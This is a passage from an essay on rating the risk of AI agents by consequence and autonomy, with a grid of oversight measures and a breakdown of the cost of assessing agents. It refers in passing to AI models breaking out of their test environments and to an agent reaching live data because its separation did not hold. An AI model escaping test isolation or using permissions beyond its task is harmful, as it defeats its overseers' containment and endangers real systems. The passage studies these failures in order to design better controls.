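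The answer also changed over time. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report describes several missed signs, weeks beforehand, that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Suppose that a breakout would cost $50 million. At a chance of one in 1,000, the expected loss is $50,000, which would pay for an independent attempt to break the isolation before the test. If the warning signs raised the chance to one in ten, the expected loss would be $5 million, and pausing the test until someone had fixed the isolation would probably have been cheaper. (The figures are invented, but the second conclusion holds for a wide range of them.)

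If an assessor counted everything an agent might reach, every agent with an internet connection would end up in the highest tier. An assessor can reasonably rate an agent by its task if something outside the agent confines it to that task and someone has recently tested that barrier with an agent at least as capable. The shop's owner needn't consider whether her agent could break into a bank, but she should assume that it can use every permission she has given it, including ones she gave for convenience and forgot.

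Rating by reach matters most when the agent's own skill could defeat the boundary, as in a security test. It also matters when the only boundary is an instruction. Replit's agent and OpenAI's agents differed greatly in ability, but in both cases the people in charge relied on a separation that didn't exist or didn't hold, and the intended task was a poor guide to the possible harm.

### Whether two axes are better than one

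Each rule misses different cases, so combining them is appealing, and the official frameworks that mix several factors already do so. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, takes its autonomy levels from Feng and calls for more rigorous controls at higher levels. To the extent that a firm's rating depends on those levels, the firm could lower the rating by adding an approval step that nobody takes seriously.

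Combining the factors into a single score can also give high-consequence and low-consequence agents the same oversight. Suppose a firm rates consequence and autonomy from 1 to 5 and multiplies the ratings. The closely supervised drug pump scores 5 × 1 = 5, and an agent that tidies photographs alone scores 1 × 5 = 5, although the pump can kill a patient. Adding the ratings also produces a tie.

A grid keeps the consequence and autonomy ratings separate. In the grid below, an agent's column depends on whether it chooses its own steps, so adding an approval step can't move the agent to a column with lighter oversight.

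| Possible consequence | Agent follows fixed steps | Agent chooses its own steps |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Log and cumulative limit | Log and cumulative limit |
| Medium | Notice after each action | Notice, and monitoring across steps |
| High | Enforced approval or a fixed limit | The same, with continuous monitoring and tested boundaries |

Under the grid, the drug pump gets enforced approval and a maximum dose, however closely the nurse supervises it. Replit's agent gets an approval step, monitoring, and a test of its separation from live data. The refunds get a cumulative limit. In all three cases, the grid does better than the autonomy-based rule, and for the refunds and Replit's agent it also requires more than the consequence-based rule.

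But the autonomy axis accounts for only part of the improvement. The cumulative limit solves the refund problem, and a consequence-based rule could include one without measuring autonomy. The autonomy columns mainly determine how much monitoring and testing an agent needs, which is useful because an agent that chooses its own steps can fail in ways nobody listed. A grid also can't correct a mistaken rating. If an assessor had put OpenAI's test in the low-consequence row because of its intended task, the grid would have required a log and a limit on actions the agents weren't expected to take.

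The grid doesn't help with the recruiting agent either, because it doesn't require anyone to compare the totals for men and women. A firm would still need a short list of uses, such as hiring and lending, that require checks for unfair treatment regardless of the agent's cell in the grid. The AI Act already has such a list, so the firm wouldn't have to write its own.

### What a grid costs to run

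Each extra axis gives people another thing to disagree about. If two raters agree on an agent's consequence 80% of the time and on its autonomy 80% of the time, and their disagreements are unrelated, they will put it in the same cell only 64% of the time. Given the low agreement that Cihon and colleagues found on actions, the true figure could be lower. Some of those disagreements won't matter, because neighbouring cells can require the same oversight, but a firm has to discuss them to find out which ones.

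The time needed to measure autonomy depends on the method. An assisted evaluation can take five rounds to establish that an agent is at L1. With 100 tasks, a person would have to stand by for 400 of the 500 runs, or about 67 hours at ten minutes a run. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects, which could reduce the work to two rounds and about 33 hours. An agent that gained a new tool every month would still need about 400 hours of testing a year, unless the certifying body accepted a shorter procedure for minor changes, as they propose.

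That may be practical for a company that sells one agent to 10,000 shops, since the time works out to less than three minutes per shop. It makes no sense for a shop owner who has connected her own agent. She can usually find out in a few minutes whether it follows a fixed procedure by reading its settings or asking the vendor. Her rating will be cruder, but it will be enough for the grid, which needs only two columns.

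She can save more effort by rating consequences first. Suppose her agent has 12 low-consequence tools, five medium and three high. The low-consequence row is the same in both columns, so she needs to consider autonomy only for the other eight tools. If the agent chooses its own steps whichever tool it uses, she can assess autonomy once for all eight and use the time she saves to check what the agent's credentials allow it to reach.
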